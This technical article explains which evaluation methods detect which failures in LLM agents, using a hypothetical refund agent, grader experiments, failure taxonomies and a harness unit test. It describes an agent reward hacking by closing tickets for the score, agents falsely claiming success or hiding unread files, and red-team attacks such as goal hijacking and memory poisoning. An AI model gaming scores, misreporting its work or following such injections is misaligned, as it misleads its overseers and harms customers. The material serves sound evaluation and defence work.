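# Which evaluation methods detect which failures in agents built on language models

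## What can fail in an agent, and what a test needs in order to notice

An agent built on a language model is a program in which the model chooses each step and ordinary software carries it out. The model reads a request, selects a tool such as a database query or a payment, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or something stops it. Evaluating an agent means running it, or one piece of it, on chosen inputs and judging the result by a stated rule. Evaluation methods differ in which failures they can detect. A test of a single tool can confirm that the tool computes the right sum, but not that the agent pays it to the right person. Even a set of a thousand complete tasks may leave out a kind of request that later causes the agent to fail.

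### The parts of an agent and of an evaluation

The model only turns text into text. The harness is the ordinary code around it that parses its output, runs the tools, keeps the memory and enforces permissions. Tools are functions the model may request. Retrieval searches a store of documents and copies the passages it finds into the context, which is the text the model reads at a given step. Memory carries notes from one step, or one conversation, to the next. The environment is everything the tools act on, including databases, files, accounts and the people who write to the agent.

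Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *JarvisGUI*, a benchmark for agents that operate phones and computers, put one step of such a system into two equations:

(aᵢ, Mᵢ) = Agent(sᵢ, D, Mᵢ₋₁)

sᵢ₊₁ = Env(sᵢ, aᵢ)

At step i, the agent takes the observed state of the environment sᵢ, the task instruction D and its memory from the previous step, and produces an action aᵢ and an updated memory Mᵢ. The action then changes the state of the environment. "Agent" here covers the model, the harness and retrieval, so a wrong action does not show which of them failed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a harness and a model working together, so a score applies to the combination. Each step's output is also part of the next step's input, so an early mistake can affect many later steps before anyone sees it, or can leave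 no sign in the result.

An evaluation has inputs, recorded observations and a grader. The inputs include the customer's message and the starting contents of the database, memory and document store. The test may record only the final reply, or it may record the trace (the sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run) or the end state (the condition of the database, files or accounts after the run). The final reply may not match the end state. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The grader, also called a verifier, oracle or judge, gives a verdict on the run. It can be a rule in code, a comparison of end states, a second language model or a person.

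The same guide contains a sample evaluation that applies several graders to one run of a support agent handling a refund. A model with a rubric judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. A state check requires a resolved ticket and a processed refund. A check on the tool calls requires that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation. The run can take at most ten turns. Each of these checks catches some bad runs that the others would pass. Without the check on tool calls, for example, an agent that never verified the customer's identity could get full marks as long as the refund went through and the conversation read well.

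### A refund agent and six ways for it to fail

A hypothetical example helps show how the methods differ. A shop runs a customer-service agent with seven tools. `get_customer` fetches the customer's record, `lookup_order` fetches the order, and `get_policy` retrieves passages from the shop's policies. `check_eligibility` applies the return rules to an order and outputs yes or no. `issue_refund` pays the refund, `escalate` hands the case to a human, and `reply` sends a message and can set the ticket's status. The agent also has a memory that persists between conversations. In an ordinary run, a customer reports a broken kettle. The agent looks up the customer, the order and the policy on damaged goods, confirms that the order is eligible, refunds the price and replies.

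This agent has six failures:

- The harness drops the second of two tool calls. When the model asks for `lookup_order` and `get_policy` in the same message, the parser keeps only the first request, and the model carries on without having seen the policy.
- A refund skips the eligibility check. The model calls `issue_refund` directly. If the customer was eligible anyway, the refund is correct and the account looks just as it should. Such a fault, which leaves the required outcome intact, is a silent fault.
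- `lookup_order` returns cents and `issue_refund` expects dollars. A kettle that cost $45.99 comes back as 4599, and the agent refunds $4,599. Each tool works as its own documentation describes.
- The agent applies a false note in its memory to later customers. One customer mentions having read that the shop no longer refunds headphones, the agent stores this as a fact, and later customers with faulty headphones get a refusal. The general name is context poisoning: false or hostile content enters the agent's context or memory and shapes later steps, whether someone planted it or the agent produced it.
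- Customers start to send requests about several items at once, and no test contained such a request. The agent refunds the first item and closes the ticket. A difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use is a distribution shift.
- The agent marks tickets as resolved because the score counts that field. The team has been tuning the agent to raise the share of resolved tickets, and the version with the best score sets the status whether or not the customer got any help. This is reward hacking, getting a good score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

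### Four conditions for noticing a fault

Software testers had a way to reason about missed faults long before language models. *Faults, Errors, Failures* (Praphamontripong, 2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of Virginia, defines a fault as a static defect in the source code, an error as the incorrect internal state that appears when the program executes the defect, and a failure as incorrect behaviour visible from outside. A fault can exist without causing an error, and an error can occur without causing a failure. The slides give the example of a function that should count the zeros in a list but starts at the second entry. Given the list 4, 6, 0, it starts from the wrong position, which is an error, but still returns the right answer, 1. A tester who tried only that list would miss the fault. Given 0, 4, 6, the function returns 0 instead of 1.

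Ammann and Offutt's textbook *Introduction to Software Testing* names four conditions for observing a failure. The test has to reach the fault. Executing the fault has to make the program's state incorrect, which testers call infection. The incorrect state has to propagate to the output or the final state. The tester then has to observe an incorrect part of that output or state. An older version of the model lacked this fourth condition. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains why it matters: most of a program's final state may be wrong while the oracle checks only parts that are right. Automated unit tests, for example, detect a corrupted value only if one of their assertions checks it, according to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019). The same paper cites a finding that infection without propagation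 is the main reason tests miss deliberately inserted defects.

For agents, it helps to divide the last two conditions slightly differently. The four conditions are then that the input reaches the fault, the fault corrupts something, the corruption spreads to what the grader reads, and the grader's rule rejects it. This division is useful because an agent's grader can read something wrong and still accept it. A model acting as judge may read a whole trace that lacks the eligibility check and pass the run. A rule that requires the status "resolved" accepts every ticket with that status, even when the status is wrong.

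Each of the six failures can get past a perfectly plausible test, because that test leaves one of the conditions unmet.

| Failure | A test that passes all the same | Condition the test leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| The harness drops the second call | Tasks in which the model never asks for two tools in one message | Reach |
| A refund skips the eligibility check | A comparison of the recorded refund with the correct one, for an eligible customer | Spread: the gap exists only in the trace |
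| Cents meet dollars | A joint run of both tools on an order that a voucher paid in full | Corrupt: zero cents is zero dollars |
| A false note enters memory | A check of the refund in the conversation that produced the note | Spread: the note does its damage in later conversations |
| Several items in one request | Any number of single-item tasks | Reach |
| Tickets closed for the score | A rule that accepts the status "resolved" | Reject |

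The scheme comes from ordinary code and fits a language model imperfectly. When a model chooses badly, there is no defective line of code. The closest thing to a fault is a tendency to choose wrongly in some situations, so a test has only some probability of reaching it. Suppose the model skips the eligibility check in one run out of ten, and runs are independent. The probability that ten trials of the same task all miss the fault is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, even if the grader would catch it every time it occurred. Getting that figure below 5% takes 29 trials. Anthropic recommends several trials per task because outputs vary, and separates the chance of at least one success in k attempts from the chance of success in all k. Customers who expect a correct refund every time need the agent to succeed in all k. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets through three trials in a row only about 42%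 of the time.

### What each method leaves out

A unit test examines one component alone, with everything around it fixed or simulated. A unit test of `issue_refund` can't detect the mismatch between cents and dollars, however detailed it is, because the mismatch is between two tools. A composition test runs two or more tools or agents together, each of which may be correct alone. It tests the handover, but only for the combinations someone thought to write down. This division is old. *Model-driven Test Design* (Johnson-Matthews, 2024) distinguishes unit tests of single methods from integration tests of how modules interact and system tests of the whole.

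A retrieval evaluation measures whether the right passages reach the model's context, regardless of what the model does with them. If `get_policy` finds the correct passage and the model ignores it, the retrieval score is still perfect, because retrieval worked. A benchmark set is a fixed collection of whole tasks, each with a grader, and the results are summarized in a score. It exercises the whole agent, but it covers only the situations its tasks include and detects only failures that affect what its graders check. Checks for reward hacking test whether a run passed by doing the task or by exploiting the grader.

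The failures a method misses depend on which condition it doesn't meet, and so does the remedy. Adding tasks can help when no existing input reaches the fault, but not when the grading rule accepts bad runs. A stricter grader will not detect the multi-item failure if every task contains only one item.

No set of tests can try everything. Johnson-Matthews counts roughly 80 octillion possible inputs to a small function that averages three whole numbers on a 32-bit machine. Testers therefore list things to exercise, and coverage is the share of that list that the tests have exercised. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. Mutation score is the share of planted faults, which are defects inserted on purpose, that the tests detect. Code coverage shows only whether tests meet the first condition, reach, whereas a test must meet all four conditions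 to detect a planted fault.

### Listing an agent's failures from its traces

The refund agent's failures are invented, so a team needs a list of its own. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and suggests looking in the bug tracker and the support queue. Turning traces into a usable list of failure types takes more care. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) documents the procedure well. It covers systems in which several agents divide a task, and presents a taxonomy called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy).

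Six experts read 150 traces from five such systems, averaging over 15,000 lines each. They started without a list of categories, noted each failing behaviour, compared it with earlier ones, and grouped their notes. They stopped when further traces showed no new kinds of failure, which took each expert more than 20 hours. Three annotators then independently labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote, merged or deleted definitions. After three rounds, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

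The result is 14 failure modes in three categories. System design issues include ignoring the stated constraints of a task, repeating steps, losing the conversation history and failing to recognise when to stop. Inter-agent misalignment includes guessing instead of asking for clarification, withholding information from another agent, and an agent acting inconsistently with its own reasoning. The three task verification modes are stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, and checking wrongly. Cemri and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 language model apply the labels, and they published 1,642 annotated traces. Against human labels, o1 reached an accuracy of 94%, but this overstates how well it detects failures because most labels do not apply to most traces. It found 77% of the labels that the experts had given.

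MAST's definitions are more useful to other teams than its numbers, but they still need to be adapted to the system being tested. The agreement figure of 0.88 is based on 15 traces in total, labeled by annotators who had spent the earlier rounds revising the definitions. The traces come mostly from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation, so the published frequencies (step repetition was the most common failure, at 15.7%) are a poor guide to how a current agent fails. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams in which each agent keeps a private context. Three MAST modes (lost history, conversation resets and repeated steps) do not arise in these teams because they require a shared process. Other failures, such as when the rest of the team never discovers an agent's capability, have no counterpart in MAST.

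Traces from ordinary use also contain few attacks. For those a team can turn to red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, revises a list that the company's red team first published in April 2025, and adds seven failure modes after a year of attacks on deployed agents:

- compromised plugins, prompt templates and other components from outside suppliers
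- goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal
- agents that claim a false identity or inflated permissions to other agents
- hidden instructions in what a screen-operating agent sees
- session context contamination
- abuse of the protocols that connect models to tools
- disclosure of the agent's own tools, prompts and approval rules

Session context contamination is the failure most relevant to the refund agent. An attacker introduces data early in a session, and the data biases later steps without triggering a safety control at any of them. The red team found this highly effective and difficult to detect, because neither the contaminating input nor any single later step looks abnormal by itself, and most of the systems did not analyse behaviour across a whole session. A grader that reads one step at a time would find nothing to reject.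 Memory poisoning was already on the 2025 list. Microsoft notes that a single successful injection is enough, after which the agent itself carries the false instruction into later sessions, much as the refund agent does with its note about headphones. Microsoft gives frequencies only in words ("very high", "high"), so the revision lists what to test for without giving rates.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) is the broadest survey of these failures. It collects more than sixty failure categories from 27 papers, which together cover 19 benchmarks, and merges the overlapping ones into six clusters: errors in calling tools and filling in their parameters, failures of planning under several constraints, decline over long tasks, failures of coordination between agents, safety and security failures, and problems with the validity of the measurement. Measurement problems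 are easy to overlook because a broken test looks like a broken agent. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it while the tests checked one particular location, so a correct agent could fail.

Albayaydh and colleagues call their work a narrative synthesis and acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently. Their broad categories can hide the source of a failure. For example, they group invented function names with wrong numbers of function calls because both are failures to identify the right tool. But a log of executed tools also shows a wrong number of calls when the harness has dropped one, and the merged label then wrongly attributes the failure to the model. The fine categories are more useful for choosing tests. The six clusters are better used at the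 end, to check whether a team's own list is missing whole areas.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts fifteen failure modes by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in the input and context, or in the surrounding system. The input and context group includes distribution shift. The system group includes tool breakdowns and outputs that are valid in form but break a business rule. The skipped eligibility check is a failure of this last kind. Sorting failures by where they arise is useful because it suggests where to put the test.

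### One symptom, several causes

Suppose a customer asks for refunds on a kettle and a toaster and gets one only for the kettle. The model may have requested both refunds while the harness ran one. It may have requested only one because it handles requests with several items poorly. The second payment may have failed and returned an error that the model ignored, or the policy passage in the context may have wrongly excluded toasters. An annotator using MAST could reasonably write "premature termination" or "no or incomplete verification" in all of these cases. Either label would be fair, but the developers still would not know whether to repair the parser, the instructions, the error handling or the policy library. They need the model's raw output, saved before the harness parses it, to see whether the model requested both refunds. They also need the payment tool's log to see whether a payment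 failed, and the saved context to see which policy the model read.

Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that failures with similar symptoms can have different causes. When information goes missing between agents, one agent may have withheld it, the other may have ignored it, or it may have been lost from the context. Some failure modes with similar symptoms also correlate with each other (up to 0.63), which can lead an automated annotator to confuse their causes. Vinay describes developers blaming the model's logic when an external tool has broken down, and searching the external system for an error when the model has called a function that does not exist. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) classifies fault types, observable symptoms and root causes separately, and analyzes the statistical associations among them. A team can do the same with three columns in a spreadsheet. The associations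 show where to look first, but they cannot establish why a particular run failed.

Successful runs also receive failure labels. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that investigates incidents in IT systems, run with three different models. With one of them, Kimi-K2, over 90% of the successful runs contained step repetition. Repetition is often sensible in this work, since an engineer would also query the same metric again to see whether a service has recovered. Incorrect verification distinguishes failed runs from successful ones much better. For the same three models, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports it in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification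 the strongest predictor of failure, but later list it among the flaws from which a run can recover. Their failed runs also had several labels each, from an average of 2.6 for Gemini-3-Flash to 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, and a count of labels does not show which problem came first.

Changing one part of the system and holding the rest fixed gives better evidence about a cause. In ChatDev, a system of agents that play the roles of a software company, Cemri and colleagues saw one agent end conversations without the agreement of the agent playing chief executive. MAST's label for this, "disobey role specification", sounds like a model ignoring its instructions. But when they changed the workflow to give the chief executive the last word, task success rose by 9.4% with the same model. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes the reverse case. A newer model appeared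 to be better than its predecessor, but it also tended to add a limit to its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once an engineer repaired the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. The equivalent experiment for the kettle and the toaster would take little work. A tester could feed the saved model output, with its two refund requests, to the harness with a simulated payment tool and count the payments.

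## Choosing what the grader reads: the reply, the end state or every step

A grader can reject a run only for something in what it reads. The final reply, the end state and the trace of a run each show different faults.

The final reply is the easiest to grade, because the grader needs only the customer's request and the agent's last message. From these, the grader can tell that the agent left a question unanswered or contradicted itself, but not whether it paid the refund it mentions. Grading the end state, by comparing the database with the correct result, finds missing refunds, wrong amounts and payments to the wrong person. However, someone has to write down the correct result beforehand, which is possible for a test task but rarely for a live customer. The comparison also doesn't cover what the agent told the customer, because messages don't change the database.

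The trace also shows skipped checks and false statements. But it records what each tool returned, which may differ from what the tool did. If `issue_refund` returned "ok" after a failed payment, the trace would look normal and only the end state would be wrong.

Choosing what the grader reads is separate from choosing whether the grader is a rule, a model or a person. A rule in code gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it checks only what its author specified. A language model can interpret prose and unfamiliar sequences of steps, but its errors are hard to predict. People can interpret them too, but slowly. None of these graders can make up for missing material, so a person who reads only the reply is no more likely than a model to notice that the agent skipped an eligibility check.

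### An experiment with known faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much it matters what the grader reads. The experiment uses a simulated support desk with the same seven tools as the refund agent. Its "agent" is a correct-by-construction script that verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, then refunds the authorised amount or escalates, and replies. The cases cover six scenarios: full refunds, refunds minus a restocking fee, late returns, non-refundable items, orders that belong to someone else, and orders already refunded. Like a real payment service, the payment tool will refund an order whose eligibility nobody has checked, so a run can skip the check and still pay the right amount.

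A second program took correct runs, changed one step in each and replayed them, so the tools produced all the later results. Each faulty run therefore has one known fault and a known correct original, called its clean parent. Of the 400 runs, 100 are clean, 175 contain silent faults, and 125 contain faults that broke the outcome, meaning that the run ended without the refund or escalation the case required. An invented promise after a correct refund counts as a silent fault here, because Mohammadi excludes the reply's text from the outcome.

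Several graders then judged all 400 runs. A rule checker applied eight rules to the trace. A reply-only judge, the language model Qwen2.5 14B, read the request and the reply. A step judge, which used the same model, read the whole trace and was told to check each step against the written procedure.

### Why 76 percent recall can mean no detection

Recall is the share of faulty runs that a grader flags. Four of the six fault types leave the reply exactly as it was in the clean run. The reply-only judge therefore can't have detected these faults, even though its recall on them was between 34% and 76%.

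Paired discrimination makes this visible. It is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the clean runs they came from. For n pairs,

Δ = (b − c) / n

where b is the number of pairs in which the grader flags only the faulty run, and c the number in which it flags only the clean one. A grader that separates every pair correctly scores 1, and a grader whose flags have nothing to do with the fault scores 0. The invented promises show the arithmetic. The reply-only judge flagged 25 of these 50 runs, a recall of 50%. It flagged only the faulty run in 10 pairs and only the clean run in 2, so Δ is 8/50, or 0.16. It had also flagged 17 of the 50 clean parents.

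The table gives the share of the 50 faulty runs of each type that each grader flagged, with paired discrimination in brackets.

| Planted fault | Changes the reply? | Breaks the outcome? | Reply-only judge | Step judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the order again instead of the policy | No | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) | 0% (0) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
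| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | Only if a fee applies | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | Yes | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | No | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) | 0% (0) |
| *Clean runs flagged* | | | 33% | 0% | 0% |

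A comparison with the correct end state would flag all 125 runs with a broken outcome and none of the 175 silent faults.

The reply-only judge's recall on the first four rows depends on the kind of case, so a different mix of cases would have changed it even with the same faults. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean full refunds, 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 clean runs about orders already refunded, and none of the other 50 clean runs. Mohammadi planted unauthorised amounts only in restocking-fee cases, where the judge flagged most clean runs too, and recall was 76%. Repeated order lookups occur in all six scenarios, and recall on them was 34%, almost the same as the 33% of clean runs that the judge flagged.

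Splitting the results by severity does not solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that broke the outcome and 45% of the silent ones, but when the faulty runs are paired with their clean parents, the differences are only +0.39 and +0.05. Both differences come entirely from the two fault types that change the reply.

Such a judge would be close to worthless in use. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, with the same mix of faults and cases as in the experiment, it would flag about 31 of the faulty runs and about 314 of the good ones, so only 9% of its flags would be right. The most extreme case was a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, when given the full trace and told to check each step. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

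### What the step judge and the rules missed

The step judge caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. It had different instructions from the reply-only judge and also saw more of the run, so Mohammadi later varied the two separately. A judge told to check each step but shown only the reply had a paired discrimination of about zero on these faults. Discrimination rose to +0.69 when the judge saw every step but was asked only about the reply. With that setup, it caught all 100 refunds that lacked the check or had the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 requests about invented products and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. The judge needs the trace to catch any of these faults, and the instruction to check each step helps it catch the less conspicuous ones.

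The step judge missed most of the replies that contained invented promises. Each of these replies ended with one of four made-up sentences, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order," although no tool at the desk can cancel a subscription. The judge caught a sentence about an apology voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 runs, even though it had been instructed that a reply may assert only what the tool results support. In the subscription case, it went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. A majority vote of three samples tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because in most of the misses none of the three samples had flagged the run. A separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tool results might do better, but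 Mohammadi did not test one.

The rule checker missed two fault types completely because its rules don't cover them. The rules require, among other things, that arguments come from the request or from earlier results, that an eligibility check comes before any refund, and that the amount matches the authorised one. They don't require the agent to read the policy, so a second lookup of a valid order breaks no rule. They also don't check the text of the reply, so every invented promise passes.

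A rule that requires the script's exact order of steps closes the first gap for scripted runs, but it is too strict for an agent driven by a language model. Mohammadi added such a rule to the existing eight, and it caught all 50 repeated lookups without flagging any clean runs. When a language model replaced the script, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other eight had accepted. In most of those 27, the agent had escalated more than once or had escalated without an eligibility check, which the written procedure requires only before money moves.

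The experiment covers two small models, one simulated desk and one planted fault per run. The zero for faults that never reach the reply holds on average for any grader that reads only the request and the reply, however capable, because its inputs are the same with or without the fault. The other figures could change with a stronger model or a different domain. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. In 60 runs driven by the Qwen model, the rules and the outcome check found 13 failures, all of them early stops. A rerun of the step judge caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops it had caught before. The seven it missed ended with replies that read like a resolution, while the planted ones ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the matter.

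### False claims of success and broken procedure in other benchmarks

Failed runs often end with a reply that sounds as if the task was completed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, defines false success as an agent claiming to have completed a task when the environment shows otherwise. The main data are 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and 1,730 of them failed. The closing message claimed success in 45–48% of the failed airline and retail runs and in 3% of the failed telecom runs. In telecom, the simulated customer can also inspect and change the system, which may discourage false claims, but Advani notes that one such domain is not enough to establish the cause.

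Five language models, each with five different prompts, then tried to tell false successes from real ones. The best combination of model and prompt reached an AUROC of 0.64. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding the benchmark's full task specification did not help (0.63). The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion, and even rated honest admissions of failure as worse than false claims of success. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

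A simple word-frequency classifier trained on labelled runs reached an AUROC of 0.83. If a team reviewed the 10% of runs that the classifier ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, against 13% with the best model judge, but half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The classifier's AUROC also fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. A team could therefore use it to choose which live conversations to review. The classifier is unnecessary in a test with a known correct result, because comparing end states exposes false successes directly, which is how the benchmark identified failed runs.

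The step judge looked for departures from a written eight-point procedure in runs of about six steps, while Advani's judges had to decide whether a long conversation had achieved its purpose. Despite this difference, both sets of results indicate that a model judge tends to accept the claims in a reply without comparing them with the record.

The problem also occurs outside customer service, in agents that review sets of files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that such agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. A rule that compares the files opened in the trace with the list of required files would find the omission without interpreting the report.

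The reverse also happens, when the end state is right and the procedure is wrong. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and had GPT-5 judge the full transcripts with the policy and the task's correct answer at hand. The judge checked four kinds of agreement:

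- between the policy and the agent's actions
- between the policy and what the agent said about it
- between the actions the agent claimed and those it executed
- between the data it retrieved and the data it reported

It also checked whether the agent had respected the user's wishes and answered every question. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes failed at least one of these checks. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking when only the end state was graded (68% against 61%), but less often when runs also had to pass the checks (16% against 27%).

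An unanswered question counts as much as a forbidden refund in these figures, so they overstate how often something serious went wrong. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed 94–95% of the flags, which suggests that the judge is usually right when it flags a run. The review covered only flagged runs, so it does not measure how many violations the judge missed.

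### The refund that skipped its eligibility check

If the refund agent skips the check and the customer was owed the full price, neither the reply nor the end state shows the fault. The end state can show it if the customer was ineligible or had to pay a restocking fee, because the agent may then refund too much. A team that can compare only end states should therefore include such customers in its tasks to make some of these faults visible.

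A rule over the trace can require that every `issue_refund` come after a `check_eligibility` for the same order that returned yes. This catches the fault even when the payment is correct. The rule has to name the order and the result, or an agent could satisfy it by checking a different order or ignoring a refusal. It should also run on the harness's log of executed calls, since the agent may report a check that never ran. The rules and the step judge both caught all 50 of Mohammadi's skipped checks, but the step judge took about ten seconds per run and the rules took practically no time. A model judge adds nothing here and is more useful for questions that depend on meaning, such as whether the reply misstates the policy.

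Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lolbench*, divided the diagnosis of 28 coding agents' failures between predefined rules and a language model. Their benchmark, LoLBench, has 100 tasks in which an agent must implement a written proposal in a large existing software system. The rules covered problems that leave observable signs, which were problems with finding the relevant code, editing it, testing it, repairing it and using tools. The language model looked for misunderstood requirements and poor plans. They did not tell it how the run had ended, so that a known failure could not bias its reading of the plan. When a run showed several problems, they divided one unit of blame among them according to confidence.

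Finding the relevant code received the largest share of the blame, an average of 30.9 units per agent. Nearly all of it came from solutions that reached some of the necessary files and modules but missed others. Such shares do not prove a cause, and a valid solution may change different files from the reference solution. Peng and colleagues therefore also gave three of the agents a file tree and an interface specification, both taken from the reference solution. The share of tasks these agents solved rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. This supports the diagnosis, but it can't separate the effect of knowing where to edit from that of knowing which interfaces to write.

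### Finding the step that went wrong

A rule that fails also identifies the step, because it fails on a particular call. A model judge often has to search for it. Mohammadi's step judge named the right step for all 209 faults it detected in which the agent had taken a wrong step, but those runs were short. For longer ones, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, built AgentScope, which works in three stages:

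1. It converts the trace into a graph. Each step becomes a node with notes on its purpose, reasoning, action and result, and the links show which steps depend on which.
2. It checks the graph separately for each of ten failure modes, such as loops, ignored instructions and premature stops. Each check states a condition that a correct run should satisfy, and a language model evaluates the parts that code cannot.
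3. From all the violations found, a model selects the decisive error, the one whose consequences best explain the failed result.

One of these checks compares the purpose stated in a reasoning step with the tool call that follows. If the refund agent wrote that it would now confirm eligibility and then called `issue_refund`, the check would report a mismatch at that call.

Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on 303 runs with planted faults. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, it identified the exact faulty step in 30% of them. A plain GPT-4o judge did so in 9% when it went through the trace step by step and in 2% when it read the whole trace at once. The planted faults belong to the same ten failure modes that AgentScope looks for, which gives it an advantage. On Who&When, an existing set of 184 runs with errors labelled by people, AgentScope still beat both plain judges with GPT-4o, but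 with GPT-5.1 it did no better than the step-by-step judge. One reason is that Who&When usually labels the first mistake, while AgentScope selects the decisive one, which may come later. Its best result in any test was 38%, so the step it names is a place to start reading the trace. Longer traces also take more time to analyse. One run of 4 steps took about 25 seconds, while one of 120 steps took more than 12 minutes and 242 model calls.

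### Checking a grader on matched runs

A team can test its own grader with Mohammadi's method before relying on it.

1. Collect clean runs from every kind of case the agent handles. Scripted runs are the easiest to get right. Real runs that someone has checked by hand are closer to actual use.
2. Make faulty copies, each with one change at a known step, and replay the tools from there. For the refund agent, one copy would omit the `check_eligibility` call and keep everything else.
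3. Compare what the grader would read in the clean run and in the faulty copy. If the two are identical, no better prompt or model will help, and the grader needs the end state or the trace.
4. Run the grader on both under the same settings and calculate paired discrimination for each fault type. A value near zero despite different inputs points to a missing rule or a poor instruction.
5. Use several wordings for planted false statements. A test with only the voucher sentence would have given the step judge a perfect score on invented promises.
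6. Count the flags on clean runs, and use enough of them. With no false alarms in 100 clean runs, the 95% interval still extends to 3.6%. If 5% of live runs were faulty, a false-alarm rate that high would make almost half of the step judge's flags wrong. Bringing the upper limit below 1% takes about 370 clean runs without a false alarm.
7. Try the grader on real runs of the agent, and have a person read some that it passed as well as some that it flagged. The ninth rule looked perfect until it met a real agent.
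8. Repeat the test whenever the judge's model, prompt or serving software changes. After an update of the software that runs the model, Mohammadi's reply-only judge gave a different verdict on 111 of the 400 runs, with the same model weights.

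## Unit tests of the harness and of single tools

The dropped tool call is the only one of the refund agent's six failures that lies entirely in the harness. A tester can find it without running a language model, because the harness handles a message the same way whether a model generated it or a programmer wrote it. An ordinary software test with a prewritten message as input is therefore enough.

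### Fixing the model's output

1. Take one model output in the raw form in which the provider delivers it. A tester can copy it from a saved trace or write it by hand.
2. Replace everything around the component with simulated parts, which programmers call test doubles or, loosely, mocks. A simulated `issue_refund` returns a prepared answer and records the call instead of paying anyone.
3. Run the one component, such as the parser, the permission check or the code that writes to memory.
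4. Check what it produced: the parsed calls and their arguments, the decision to allow or refuse, or the changed state.

The following Python test catches the dropped second call. `model_message` builds a message in the provider's format, `SimulatedTools` returns prepared answers and keeps a list of calls, and `run_step` is the harness's own function for handling one message.

```python
def test_runs_both_calls_in_one_message():
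    message = model_message(
        call("c1", "lookup_order", {"order_id": "A17"}),
        call("c2", "get_policy", {"topic": "damaged goods"}),
    )
    tools = SimulatedTools(
        lookup_order={"item": "kettle", "status": "delivered"},
        get_policy="Refund damaged goods in full.",
    )

    context = run_step(message, tools)

    assert tools.calls == [
        ("lookup_order", {"order_id": "A17"}),
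        ("get_policy", {"topic": "damaged goods"}),
    ]
    assert context.answered_calls == ["c1", "c2"]
```

In the faulty harness, `tools.calls` contains only the order lookup, so the test fails. Small changes to the test would make it miss the fault. If the tester passed a handwritten list of parsed calls directly to the code that executes them, the test would skip the parser, where the fault is. The test would also pass if it checked only that `lookup_order` had run, because the faulty harness still runs that call.

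The last line checks that each call gets its own result. In Gemini-CLI, Google's command-line agent, a session could end up with different numbers of calls and results. The provider then rejected the request, and every later prompt in that session produced the same error. This case comes from *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,037 bug reports from Gemini-CLI, OpenAI's Codex, and the agent frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. In 255 of them, the failure depended on both a particular model output and how the harness handled it.

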